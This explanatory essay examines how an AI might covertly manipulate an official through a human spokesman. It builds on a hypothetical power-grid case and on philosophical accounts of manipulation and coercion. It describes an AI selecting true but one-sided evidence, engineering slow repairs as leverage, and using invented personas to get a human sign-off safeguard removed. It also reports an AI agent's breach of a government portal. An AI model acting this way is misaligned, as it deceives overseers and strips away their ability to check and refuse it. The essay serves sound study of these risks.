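# How an AI could covertly shape an official's beliefs through a human spokesman

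## The AI, the spokesman, the official and the public

Influence is any process by which one party changes what another believes, wants or does. It is covert when the person being influenced cannot see whose aims a message serves. An old way to hide those aims is to have somebody else deliver the message. Companies have paid front groups to argue for them, and politicians have read out speeches that their aides wrote. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft some speeches, condense reports and select evidence for busy officials. An AI that favoured a particular decision could therefore influence an official, and the public she answers to, through a human spokesman who may not know he is speaking for it.

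Covert influence on an official's beliefs matters for human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, refuse and reverse what an AI system does. Oversight ultimately depends on a person who can refuse, and she decides based on what she believes. If the AI has influenced those beliefs, her power to refuse may be a weaker check on the AI than it appears.

### The power-grid case

In a hypothetical case, an AI operates a country's power grid, but a human engineer must approve any major change, such as cutting supply to a region or taking a main transmission line out of service. The energy minister, who is not an engineer, must decide whether to keep this rule. The grid company's spokesman, whom she has known for years, briefs both her and the press. The AI writes his briefings and chooses the evidence in them. Nobody threatens or bribes the minister.

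Suppose one briefing lists the nights last winter when the wait for a signature slowed a repair and left homes dark. Every entry is true, but the list omits the nights when an engineer refused a change and turned out to be right. The spokesman checks each entry, finds it accurate and tells the minister so with conviction. She has heard nothing false, and she now leans towards dropping the rule.

A spokesman here is anyone who passes on messages that an AI has written, chosen or shaped, whether or not he knows it. A civil servant who pastes a chatbot's summary into a note for the minister is a spokesman in this sense.

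The AI's shortest path to the minister is through the spokesman, and a longer one also passes through the press. Readers come to think that the rule causes power cuts, and they tell the minister and pollsters so. She then hears from voters what she has already heard from the spokesman, and may well take this for independent confirmation, although both messages came from the AI. Influence can also enter through her own office, where staff use language models to summarize what the grid company sends. If officials put similar questions to similar chatbots, the repeated answers can look like consensus. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* raises this risk about real ministries. The spokesman also reports back which arguments the minister doubted, and the AI uses this to draft the next briefing.

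Even if a minister never uses a chatbot, an AI could still influence her through her office. Britain's technology secretary and its AI minister do not use chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026), but a government spokesperson said that AI tools "support the work that they direct". Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports from dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, that AI already summarises ministers' briefings in Westminster. Some governments restrict such uses. The interim strategy of Ireland's finance department, as The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026) describes it, bars AI from generating memos for government or ministerial speeches and permits it only as an aid, while other Irish departments allow AI to write first drafts that staff then check.

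Official answers about ministers' chatbot use can mislead. Germany's digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his ministerial role, but Wildberger himself had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts.

### What the AI is, and why it might favour one answer

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a huge amount of text and uses them to produce new text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections each time it makes a mistake. In post-training, they refine the model, often by rewarding outputs people prefer and penalising those they dislike.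 An AI agent is a model that developers have given tools, such as memory, a web browser or control of other software, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The grid AI acts as an agent when it reroutes power, but does roughly what any chatbot does when it drafts a briefing.

A model can become biased at each stage of training. The text it learns from may already be slanted. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* describes a search for state-coordinated Chinese material in training data. As many as 23% of the documents that mention Chinese leaders or institutions contained such material. Only about 12% of all matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering by source would miss most of them. Post-training may add further bias. Bengio and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for what people prefer may also reward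 it for manipulating them.

The spokesman's request can also bias the AI's answer. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests using the kind of prompt an official might write, asking which policy the evidence most strongly supports. In one test, the answer reversed when the researchers changed the politician the text was meant for from a member of a centre-left party to a member of a centre-right one, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Other prompts showed no such effect, and AlgorithmWatch does not claim to have measured how often it occurs. Still, a spokesman who types "brief the minister on what the sign-off rule costs us" may have introduced much of the bias before the AI responds, because the request covers only the rule's drawbacks.

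### Who wants the rule gone

The same briefing could come out of three quite different situations.

In one case, the AI pursues an aim of its own, meaning that its outputs keep pushing towards some result as circumstances change, much as a chess program's moves push towards checkmate. The AI need not have feelings or a plan for the world. An AI that developers had rewarded for restoring power quickly might come to treat the engineer's signature as an obstacle, without anyone at the grid company knowing. A briefing that got the signature requirement dropped would then serve the AI's aim as well as a faster switch would.

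In another case, the AI serves a hidden principal, a party whose aims the message advances but whom the audience cannot see. The principal might be an executive who wants to avoid paying the engineers' salaries, or a foreign government that wants a grid no human checks. The principal could instruct the AI to argue against the rule, or have it trained to have a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to advance the principal's interests. The spokesman may know about the principal or may be as deceived as the minister.

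The AI could also shape the official's beliefs without anyone intending it. For example, an AI trained on text in which human sign-off mostly appears as a source of delay might produce a one-sided briefing when the spokesman asks a leading question. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early research paper on persuasion by AI, defines AI persuasion as a process in which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone meant them to. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of that.

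To the minister, a model biased by its training, an AI with its own aim and an AI serving a hidden principal all look alike. She could probably tell them apart by questioning them further. If she asked for the best case in favour of the rule, a model that was merely biased might well give it, because it would have no reason to hold back. An AI with its own aim or a hidden principal would have a reason to give a weak case. The remedies differ too. A hidden principal can go to prison, but nobody is to blame for a lopsided training set, and punishing the spokesman would not correct it.

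Researchers have taken the general worry seriously for some years. Burtell and Woodside warned that highly persuasive AI could contribute to people losing control of their own future. Writers of takeover scenarios and fiction have imagined politicians whose staff, reports and letters from voters all reflect a single AI's view. These stories show that such influence is conceivable and help readers think through its steps, but neither they nor the power-grid case is evidence that it has happened.

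### The search for a real case

A short search in October 2026 found no confirmed case of an AI steering an official through a human intermediary towards a decision that the AI, or someone behind it, wanted. The search was far from exhaustive, and a successful operation would leave little trace, so this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. Some known cases come close, but each lacks some element of the full scenario.

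The case closest in structure involved no intent. Police in the English West Midlands used Microsoft's Copilot while preparing intelligence on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Copilot generated a reference to a past match against West Ham that had never taken place, and the claim went into the material behind a decision to bar the club's fans from a game in Birmingham, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs that the force did not use AI and had blamed the mistake on one individual. He later apologised and named Copilot as the source, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). For some weeks, then, a senior officer had been an unwitting spokesman to Parliament for a chatbot's error.

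South Africa came close to something similar when its communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy that contained at least six invented sources. In the opinion piece *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight*, McCrindle quotes the minister's view that AI-generated citations had probably been included without being checked. A bigger claim is that AI influenced the American tariffs of April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that would yield the published numbers, and several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the episode, concedes that nobody can prove the link.

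Cases with a hidden human principal are easier to find than cases with a hidden AI, though most don't involve a real spokesman. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonates U.S. Secretary of State to Target Officials* (2025) records an attempt to reach officials with a synthetic voice, which imitated a speaker instead of working through a trusted person who believed what he said. OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated, describes an operation aimed at the public. It involved some 200,000 suspected bot accounts, 200 of which used AI content to sway American opinion on data centres and energy policy. Bengio and colleagues note that when AI companies investigated earlier influence operations, they found little sign that people had shared the content widely.

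A Californian case has more parts of this scenario. The board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against new clean-heat rules after more than 20,000 emailed comments opposed them. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, a firm that sells AI-assisted advocacy software, to deliver the comments. The agency doubted that they were authentic and made inquiries, but too few people replied for it to reach a conclusion. Its spokeswoman told Government Technology that she could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board. The case therefore involved a principal in the background, an official decision and an apparent public between them. However, nobody has shown that the comments changed a vote, and people, not the AI, chose the goal.

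The closest reported example of an AI acting on its own initiative comes from a UK government safety test. AI agents in the test reached the open internet and, according to Digital Health Insights, targeted software developers who didn't know about the experiment.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the responsible agency by email in September. OpenAI staff had used AI to write parts of that email, including the choice of words, and humans reviewed and sent it, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. The company's strategy chief had told a parliamentary inquiry that he did not think AI had been used but would check. The government thus learned of an AI's misconduct partly in words chosen by an AI, though nothing suggests that the AI was trying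 to soften the government's reaction. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox the agency checked once a day, so it would have been a poor way to influence officials.

The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* uses a detection tool to estimate that AI drafts one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reports that academics using a different method found AI-assisted content in 243 of 4,200 Westminster speeches, a little under 6%. The first figure is a share of words and the second a share of speeches, and both rely on software that infers authorship from style.

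Speakers do not always admit to using AI. Hamish Hansford, a senior Australian national security official, told an audience in August 2025 that Copilot "didn't write this speech". According to the personal blog hey.paris, documents obtained by the news site Crikey show that he took sections of the speech nearly word for word from Copilot. Startup Daily's *Australia's national security boss used Microsoft's Copilot to write counter-terrorism speeches* (2025) also draws on Crikey's work. This means that people of standing already routinely deliver a machine's words as their own, as the spokesman does in the power-grid case, though none of this is steering.

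Nobody has confirmed that an AI, or a person behind it, has used that arrangement to get a decision. Whether it could work depends on matters that the grid case leaves open. One is whether anyone has wronged the minister if every item in the briefing is true and nobody forced her, and at what point choosing evidence stops being argument. The case also leaves open whether she would have believed the same words from a screen, how far such messages can move a person or a country, and whether it helps that they promise warm homes. If the voters end up agreeing with her, it is not obvious whether that makes the decision legitimate or only shows how far the influence reached. The minister is also deciding about the safeguard itself. Once she drops the rule, no engineer will be able to refuse the AI's next major change, and she will have given up that check believing that the choice was hers.

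## How manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion

The energy minister in the power-grid case heard nothing false, and nobody forced her. Whether anyone wronged her depends on how the briefing influenced her. Philosophers usually distinguish rational persuasion, which works through reasons, from coercion, which works through force or threats, and place manipulation between them. They disagree about what manipulation is, so the briefing counts as manipulation under some definitions but not others.

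### Persuasion and deception

Rational persuasion is influence by reasons and evidence that the target can inspect and reject. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add that the persuader's goals must be transparent. Their test is whether the evidence holds up when the target examines it. Suppose the briefing had listed both the nights when waiting for a signature left homes without power and the nights when an engineer rightly refused a change. Suppose it had also disclosed that the grid company's AI drafted it and that the company would save money without the rule. If the minister had read all that and still wanted the rule removed, the spokesman would have persuaded her.

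Some acceptable appeals give no new reasons. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may give smokers no new information, yet they are not obviously manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, uses this example to show that manipulation can't be defined as all influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. A photograph of a family in a cold flat would not by itself make the briefing manipulative, and much would depend on whether that family's night was typical.

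Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of telling someone about real, recent plane crashes to stop him from boarding a plane. The list of dark nights would be deceptive if whoever chose it knew that the engineers' refusals had sometimes helped and wanted the minister to think they never had. If the AI produced the list without that aim, she would still hold a false belief, but nobody would have deceived her. Carroll and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers all treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

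### Threats, offers and the baseline

Coercion is influence by force or threat that leaves the target no acceptable alternative. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from coercion that works on the will. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim able to choose but makes only one choice bearable.

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees. Both definitions need a baseline to compare the proposal with. In a 1969 essay that is still central to the subject, Robert Nozick considered two baselines, what normally happens and what morality requires. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal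 morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the owner is making a threat.

Suppose the AI tells the minister, through the spokesman, that the north of the country will lose power tonight unless she drops the rule. Power normally stays on, and the company owes it to its customers, so this is a threat on either baseline. A true warning that repairs take longer when an engineer has to sign for them is not a threat, because nobody is proposing to slow them. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think coercion comes from people, not mere circumstances.

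In a less obvious case, the AI quietly slows repairs all winter, then has the spokesman promise that they will be twice as fast once the rule is gone. This is an offer compared with the winter the minister has just had, but compared with the service the company owed the country, it is a threat to keep withholding that service. On Nozick's view it would count as a threat, since she would prefer prompt repairs with no conditions. Another philosopher, Zimmerman, thought that an offer can coerce when the person making it also keeps the target from something better. The AI is doing much the same as the employer in his example, who offers badly paid work while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere.

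Critics have attacked both of Nozick's baselines and his reliance on the recipient's preference. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, summarises Harry Frankfurt's objection that the normal course of events is too unstable to serve as a standard. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a worse offer. Alan Wertheimer accepted several baselines, with the right one depending on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

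Wertheimer also proposed a two-part test, in which the proposal must be wrongful and the victim must be morally entitled to give in. Someone told to commit a murder or have his flowers trampled is not entitled to give in. By the same reasoning, the minister might be entitled to give up the rule if that kept hospitals running through January, but hardly if it only spared the capital one evening without street lights.

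Other philosophers object to putting morality into the definition of coercion. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be acting properly and still seems to be coercing somebody. For the minister, though, a moral baseline is safer, because an AI that runs the grid can't change what the company owes the public. If the baseline were what normally happens, the AI could change it and so make a threat look like an offer.

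Joseph Raz held that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation corrupts the way she chooses between them. Carroll and colleagues blur this line by suggesting that a search engine exerts coercive power over people who depend on it when it hides results to suit its own objectives. A briefing that left out a workable third choice, such as paying an engineer to be on call all night, would be similar. But the minister could still choose that option if she thought of it. The briefing fits manipulation better because it would damage her deliberation without changing her options.

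An open threat is of little use to an AI acting covertly, because a threat works only if the target knows about it. The rest of the problem therefore depends on what manipulation is.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Covert here means that the target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. The one-sided briefing fits this definition well, because the minister knows that the spokesman wants to convince her but not that a machine picked the nights on the list and left others out.

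An experiment gives some support to the idea that concealment matters. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw notices during the conversation that named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of people who saw no notices. However, the notices also made participants think the chatbot less ethical and less reliable, so ordinary distrust may have caused part of the effect. The study also could not show that manipulation has to be hidden, because it defined AI manipulation as covert steering. In an earlier trial with 12 volunteers, the chatbot was often so blatant that people saw through it unaided, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

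Plenty of manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone doesn't hide what he is doing, and people who are being guilt-tripped often know exactly what the other person wants. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator must still hide his intention, but the teenager doesn't hide that either.

Hidden influence can also improve a person's reasoning. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that order a pupil's maths exercises so that she learns faster. She may never notice the ordering. Susser and colleagues could answer that such a program exploits no weakness, which seems right. If so, manipulation differs from good teaching more because it exploits a weakness than because it is hidden.

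Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, in which manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The minister may have no false belief about any particular night, but she focuses on the repairs the rule delayed and never thinks of the accidents it prevented.

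Specialists disagree even about which account of manipulation is the most influential. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) names the hidden influence account, while *Interpersonal Manipulation* names Noggle's.

Nagging is a problem for Noggle's account too, because the parent who finally buys the phone may just be worn out, without believing anything false or feeling anything inappropriate. In 2025 Noggle revised his account to cover such cases. He argued that pressure manipulates people by getting them to act against their own better judgement, and that acting this way is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry leaves open whether this will convince other philosophers.

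His account also raises the question of whose standards count. Some philosophers with similar views ask whether the influencer thinks the target's new state of mind is faulty, and others ask whether it actually is. Suppose whoever chose the list sincerely believed that the rule was useless and that the engineers' successful refusals were flukes that would only confuse the minister. That person would think the briefing had led her to the truth.

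Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that a sincere persuader can still manipulate someone by withholding accurate information. In his example, the persuader believes her thesis is true and well supported. She knows of accurate information that the listener might count against the thesis, and she deliberately withholds that information in case it misleads him. The listener has no compelling reason to expect her to do this. Breakey thinks this usually wrongs the listener, who would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant and has not agreed to let somebody else filter it. The method also works only while the listener doesn't know about it.

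Listeners expect one-sidedness from some speakers. Jurors know that the rules keep certain evidence from them, and customers know that a salesman is there to sell. The minister knows who pays the spokesman, so perhaps she should have discounted what he told her. But she has known him for years, and he may present himself as giving her the full picture. Breakey holds that wrongful manipulation can occur when expectations conflict like this, even if the persuader thinks it obvious that they are acting as an advocate. Lack of time is a reasonable excuse for leaving things out of a single short briefing, but a weaker one when the briefings continue all winter.

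Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, starts from the fact that manipulation can be overt and defines it as careless influence. The manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows the target good reasons for what he wants her to do or believe. One of Klenk's examples is sharing fake news to show which group one belongs to. The person sharing it may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but has chosen the story without regard to its truth. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggested lazy people, and many manipulators are cunning.

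Klenk's account handles nagging easily, but it is hard to fit Breakey's persuader into it, because she cares a great deal about reasons and offers only sound ones, yet still keeps some from her listener. The account may also count too much as manipulation. Suppose an AI learns that a minister trusts only complete briefings, and gives her one purely because it will convince her. On Klenk's account this would be manipulation, because the AI chose its method only for its effect, even though the minister has all the reasons she needs. A defender of Klenk could accept that result, since the same AI would leave out awkward facts as soon as doing so worked better.

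One old example fits none of the three accounts. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. The man gets what he wants without hiding anything from her or giving her a false belief, and she knows that she has no good medical reason to admit him. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats this as manipulating a situation instead of a mind. Similarly, if the law suspended the sign-off rule after a certain number of slow repairs, an AI could get the rule suspended by causing that many slow repairs.

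### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms that manipulation can cause. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to deliberate for herself, and on their definition every attempt at manipulation involves it, even one that fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the target's interests. If a manipulative briefing got the minister to drop a useless rule, she would have suffered process harm but no outcome harm.

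Not everybody accepts that manipulation is always harmful. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that it isn't even typically bad, because people routinely use mild forms of it to put others at ease and avoid awkwardness. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away seems to do right on balance, though an honest way would have been better. Akbulut and colleagues can accept that judgment because they call manipulation harmful only *pro tanto*, meaning that the harm always counts against it but other considerations may outweigh it.

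The distinction affects what a law can prohibit. As Akbulut and colleagues read it, the European Union's AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes and prohibits certain techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. An official acting against the grid company would have to show that such harm had occurred or was likely, but dropping a safeguard may do no visible harm until someone needs it.

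Before releasing a model, developers can observe what it writes but not how it will affect people afterwards, and they can't ethically cause serious harm to volunteers to find out. So Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm and outcome harm separately. They measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, both when they had told it to use such cues and when they had given it only a covert goal. They measured outcome harm by recording changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of those changes, so a developer who measured only one kind of harm would learn little about the other.

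The experiment's design also shows how hard the spokesman's briefing would be to detect. Instead of talking to the model, participants in the comparison group turned over information cards that the researchers had selected to favour one answer. The experiment therefore measured what a conversation adds to one-sided information, but not the effect of that information alone. A briefing that contains only true entries and no emotional pressure resembles those cards more than it resembles the chatbot.

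Akbulut and colleagues' definition of outcome harm also fits consumers better than officials, because it covers only harm that the change does to the person targeted. Dropping the rule could greatly help the minister's career while leaving everyone else with a grid that no engineer can stop. For an official, the measure has to include harm to the people she serves.

### Whether a machine can manipulate

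Many definitions of manipulation mention the manipulator's intent, and it is unclear whether an AI intends anything. Carroll and colleagues try to describe manipulation without settling whether machines have minds, using four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects from the system's actions to its reward. If one of the paths passes through a person's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change them. In the grid case, the AI's reward might depend on how fast repairs are made, which depends on the rule, which depends on what the minister believes. An AI whose reward covered only tonight's repairs would have little incentive to change her beliefs, but one whose reward covered several years might have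 a strong incentive. Even then, it may never act on the incentive, perhaps because its training was too short for it to learn that briefings can change rules.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They cite several more precise definitions. In the simplest, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Researchers mostly cannot see enough of a language model's inner workings to check what it foresees. They could instead change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts in a way that preserves its influence. For example, an investigator could ask the grid AI to brief one minister who can abolish the rule and another who has no say in it. If only the first minister got slanted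 briefings, chance and lopsided training data would both be poor explanations for the difference.

The other two dimensions are no easier to measure. Asking people whether an AI changed their minds may prompt them to say yes. Judging harm means comparing the minister's beliefs with those she would have held without the AI. Without it, she would still have been briefed, probably by a human with his own slant.

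Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation. Requiring intent is a problem because nobody has an agreed way to detect it, but without that requirement the definition would include accidents, such as a harmful move that a system tries once at random during training. They lean towards requiring covertness, arguing that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. A nagged parent fits neither description, since he knows about the influence and doesn't welcome it, but could still say no. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* takes a looser position a few months later, accepting covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warning that relying on it sometimes backfires.

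The Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets out several views on whether machines can manipulate. One is that manipulation requires no intention. Another is that it requires intention, so machines never manipulate. Two intermediate views are that machines manipulate in a looser sense, and that the fault lies with designers who took too little care.

Manipulation probably doesn't require a calculated intention to mislead, even in humans. Small children can be manipulative before they can make complicated plans. Marcia Baron has argued that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. If a child doesn't need such an intention, it is hard to see why an AI would.

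Klenk's account seems the most useful here because it lets us examine what explains a system's output without asking what the system intended. Suppose developers trained a model on human ratings, and raters tended to approve of answers that sounded authoritative. The model would learn to sound authoritative whether or not it was right. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible reason language models sound confident when they make mistakes. The model's confidence would then have nothing to do with giving people good reasons, even though nobody had intended to deceive them. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for a system's safety however unpredictably it behaves.

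### Five versions of the briefing

The table applies the definitions to five things the spokesman might bring the minister. The AI wrote all five, and the minister knows this except where noted.

| What the minister receives | Coercion | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true and complete briefing | No | No | No | Only if the AI was complete purely because it works |
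| A true but one-sided briefing | No | Yes, if she can't easily discover what is missing | Yes, if it distorts her picture of the rule | Yes, if the AI chose the entries for effect |
| Flattery about her grasp of the grid | No | No, if she recognises it | Yes, if she comes to overrate her judgement | Yes |
| A true and complete briefing that conceals its AI author | No | Yes | Yes, if she trusts it more for thinking a person wrote it | Yes, if the concealment is there to win her trust |
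| A threat of blackouts | Yes | No | No | No |

The threat is not manipulation on any of the three accounts, because the minister can see it, it gives her no false belief, and it gives her a real reason to comply, even though making it is wrong. The accounts disagree most clearly about flattery. If the spokesman tells her that few ministers have understood the grid so quickly, she may know he is flattering her and enjoy it anyway, though his praise has no bearing on whether the rule is any good.

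The verdicts on the one-sided briefing depend on facts that the minister can't find in it, such as what the AI left out and why. They also suggest different remedies. Telling her that the list is a selection would address the hiding, and adding the missing nights would correct her picture of the rule. Neither would fix the AI's indifference, because an AI that chooses facts for their effect can produce another slanted briefing next week. Its developers would need to address that in how they train it.

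When a briefing's author is concealed, it is unclear what the minister must be unaware of for the influence to count as hidden. Carroll and colleagues list several candidates, including how a system reaches its decisions, how it was trained, and whether a system is involved at all, and they doubt that one answer suits every context. Ministers routinely read unsigned work, and few would feel manipulated on learning that a junior official had drafted a page. An AI author is different here because the rule restrains the AI itself. A minister who knew the AI had written the briefing would have reason to ask an engineer to check it, even if it looked complete.

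## What a human spokesman adds and conceals

When the spokesman briefs the minister, she treats him as the source of what she hears. However, the words are the AI's, and the aim behind them may be too. The spokesman adds things the AI doesn't have, such as the trust he has earned from her over years, and these also make her less likely to ask who else is involved.

### Three roles behind one voice

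In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the everyday word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator produces the sounds. The author chooses the sentiments and the words. The principal is the party whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. People tend to assume that one person fills all three roles, but different people often fill them. Someone who reads a deposition aloud animates words that he didn't write and need not believe. An interpreter may translate a speech that an aide wrote and a politician is committed to.

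In the power-grid case, the spokesman is the animator and the AI is the author. The principal is harder to identify, because Goffman's definition combines holding a position with being committed to it. *Participation* (2004), a handbook chapter that restates his scheme, describes the principal as the party socially responsible for what is said. If the AI has an aim of its own, the hidden AI holds the position expressed in the briefing and benefits from the message, but the visible grid company will have to answer for it.

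Goffman also noticed that people speak in a particular capacity, and can change it within one conversation. When the spokesman says "we lost eleven nights to paperwork", he speaks for the company. If he then puts his notes away and says "between you and me, I'd drop the rule", he speaks as an old acquaintance, and the minister will probably give that remark more weight. Yet the AI could have supplied both sentences. Goffman warned that even when people talk without a script, they do not always use their own words or take the position those words express. A spokesman who read the AI's briefing that morning may repeat its arguments over lunch without remembering where he got them.

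### Four kinds of spokesman

A knowing agent knows that the AI wrote the message and whose aims it serves, and delivers it perhaps for money or because he shares the aim. An employee reading drafted text may know that software wrote it but have no particular opinion about the sign-off rule. He reads it out because that is his job. A sincere convert has come to believe the message, often after working on it with the AI. A deceived spokesman has been misled about the source and might think, for example, that the company's engineers compiled the list of dark nights.

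Suppose the minister asks each of them who put the briefing together. The knowing agent must lie or give himself away. The employee would probably tell her that an AI drafted it, since he has no reason not to. The convert might tell her the same and add that he has checked every entry and agrees with it. The deceived man would name the engineers, mistakenly believing that they did it. His answer is the most dangerous of the four, because it gives her a false reason to stop asking.

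A spokesman can also change from one kind to another. An employee who reads out the AI's drafts for months may become a convert. If he then learns that a foreign government trained the AI to argue against the rule, and he says nothing, he becomes a knowing agent.

### What the person contributes

The minister trusts the spokesman because his past briefings proved reliable. Judging a source by its record is sensible, but it works less well if the source has changed. If people at the company wrote the earlier briefings, their good record is weak evidence about the AI that took over the drafting in November, and the minister would have no reason to notice the change.

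The spokesman can also telephone the official, and before a vote she will give him ten minutes that she would not give to an unsolicited document. He also has the legal standing, which an AI lacks, to sign a statement on the company's behalf or give evidence to a parliamentary committee.

Finally, the spokesman can be held to account. He may lose his job if he tells the official something false, so he has a reason to check the briefing and she has a reason to rely on it. This protects her only against errors he can find. He can look up whether a repair on 9 January waited three hours for a signature, but unless he already knew about the night in February when an engineer stopped a dangerous switch, he would struggle to discover that the AI had left it out.

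Using a real person has drawbacks for an AI with an aim of its own. The person may refuse, forget the best argument or talk to a journalist. He also slows the AI down, which could matter because AI loses its advantage over human persuaders when it has to write at human speed.

An AI could avoid these problems by inventing a person. Rosenberg, who worked at an AI company, warned in his opinion paper *The Manipulation Problem* (2023) of "virtual spokespeople", realistic artificial faces and voices that argue for a third party. He compared them to a thermostat, which adjusts the heating in response to a room's temperature until the room reaches the chosen setting. A virtual spokesman would read the listener's reaction to each argument and adjust the next one. Rosenberg expected such systems to notice changes in expression and complexion too slight for a human salesman to see, and to remember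 which approaches worked on each listener. His paper offers no experiment showing that they would persuade people better.

A text-only persona is even simpler. In the UK government safety test mentioned earlier, AI agents contacted software developers online. An agent could do this under a made-up name, and the developer may have no practical way to check who is writing, since people who work together on free software often never meet.

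An invented persona is cheap, easy to control and easy to copy, but it fails once someone establishes that the person does not exist. It also has no history with the minister, and no committee can summon it. The grid company's spokesman would pass any identity check because he is who he claims to be. But confirming his identity only establishes who the animator is (the person speaking), and gives the minister no information about the author (whoever composed the message).

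### Why his sincerity says little about the briefing

An experienced minister may believe she can tell when somebody is lying to her. Suppose she is right, and 60% of liars and 20% of honest speakers show signs of lying, such as evasive answers. These figures are invented, but the reasoning works with any figures where liars show the signs more often.

If the spokesman shows no such signs, that is evidence that he is honest, because honest speakers show none 80% of the time and liars only 40% of the time. If she first thought he was equally likely to be lying or honest, she should now put the chance that he is lying at one in three.

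But the official needs to know whether the briefing gives a fair picture of the rule. If the spokesman sincerely believes whatever the AI gives him, he will show signs of lying 20% of the time, whether the briefing is fair or misleading. His manner therefore shouldn't change her mind about the briefing. If she thought there was an even chance that it was fair before he spoke, she should still think so afterward.

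Judging the spokesman's honesty helps the official only to the extent that he would recognise a misleading briefing, and in practice she won't know whether he would. Suppose that half of all spokesmen with a misleading briefing know what is wrong with it and lie, while the other half believe it. Overall, 60% of those with a misleading briefing would then show no signs of lying, compared with 80% of those with a fair one. Seeing no signs should raise her confidence that the briefing is fair from 50% to about 57%. If only one in ten knew the briefing was misleading, her confidence should rise to about 51%.

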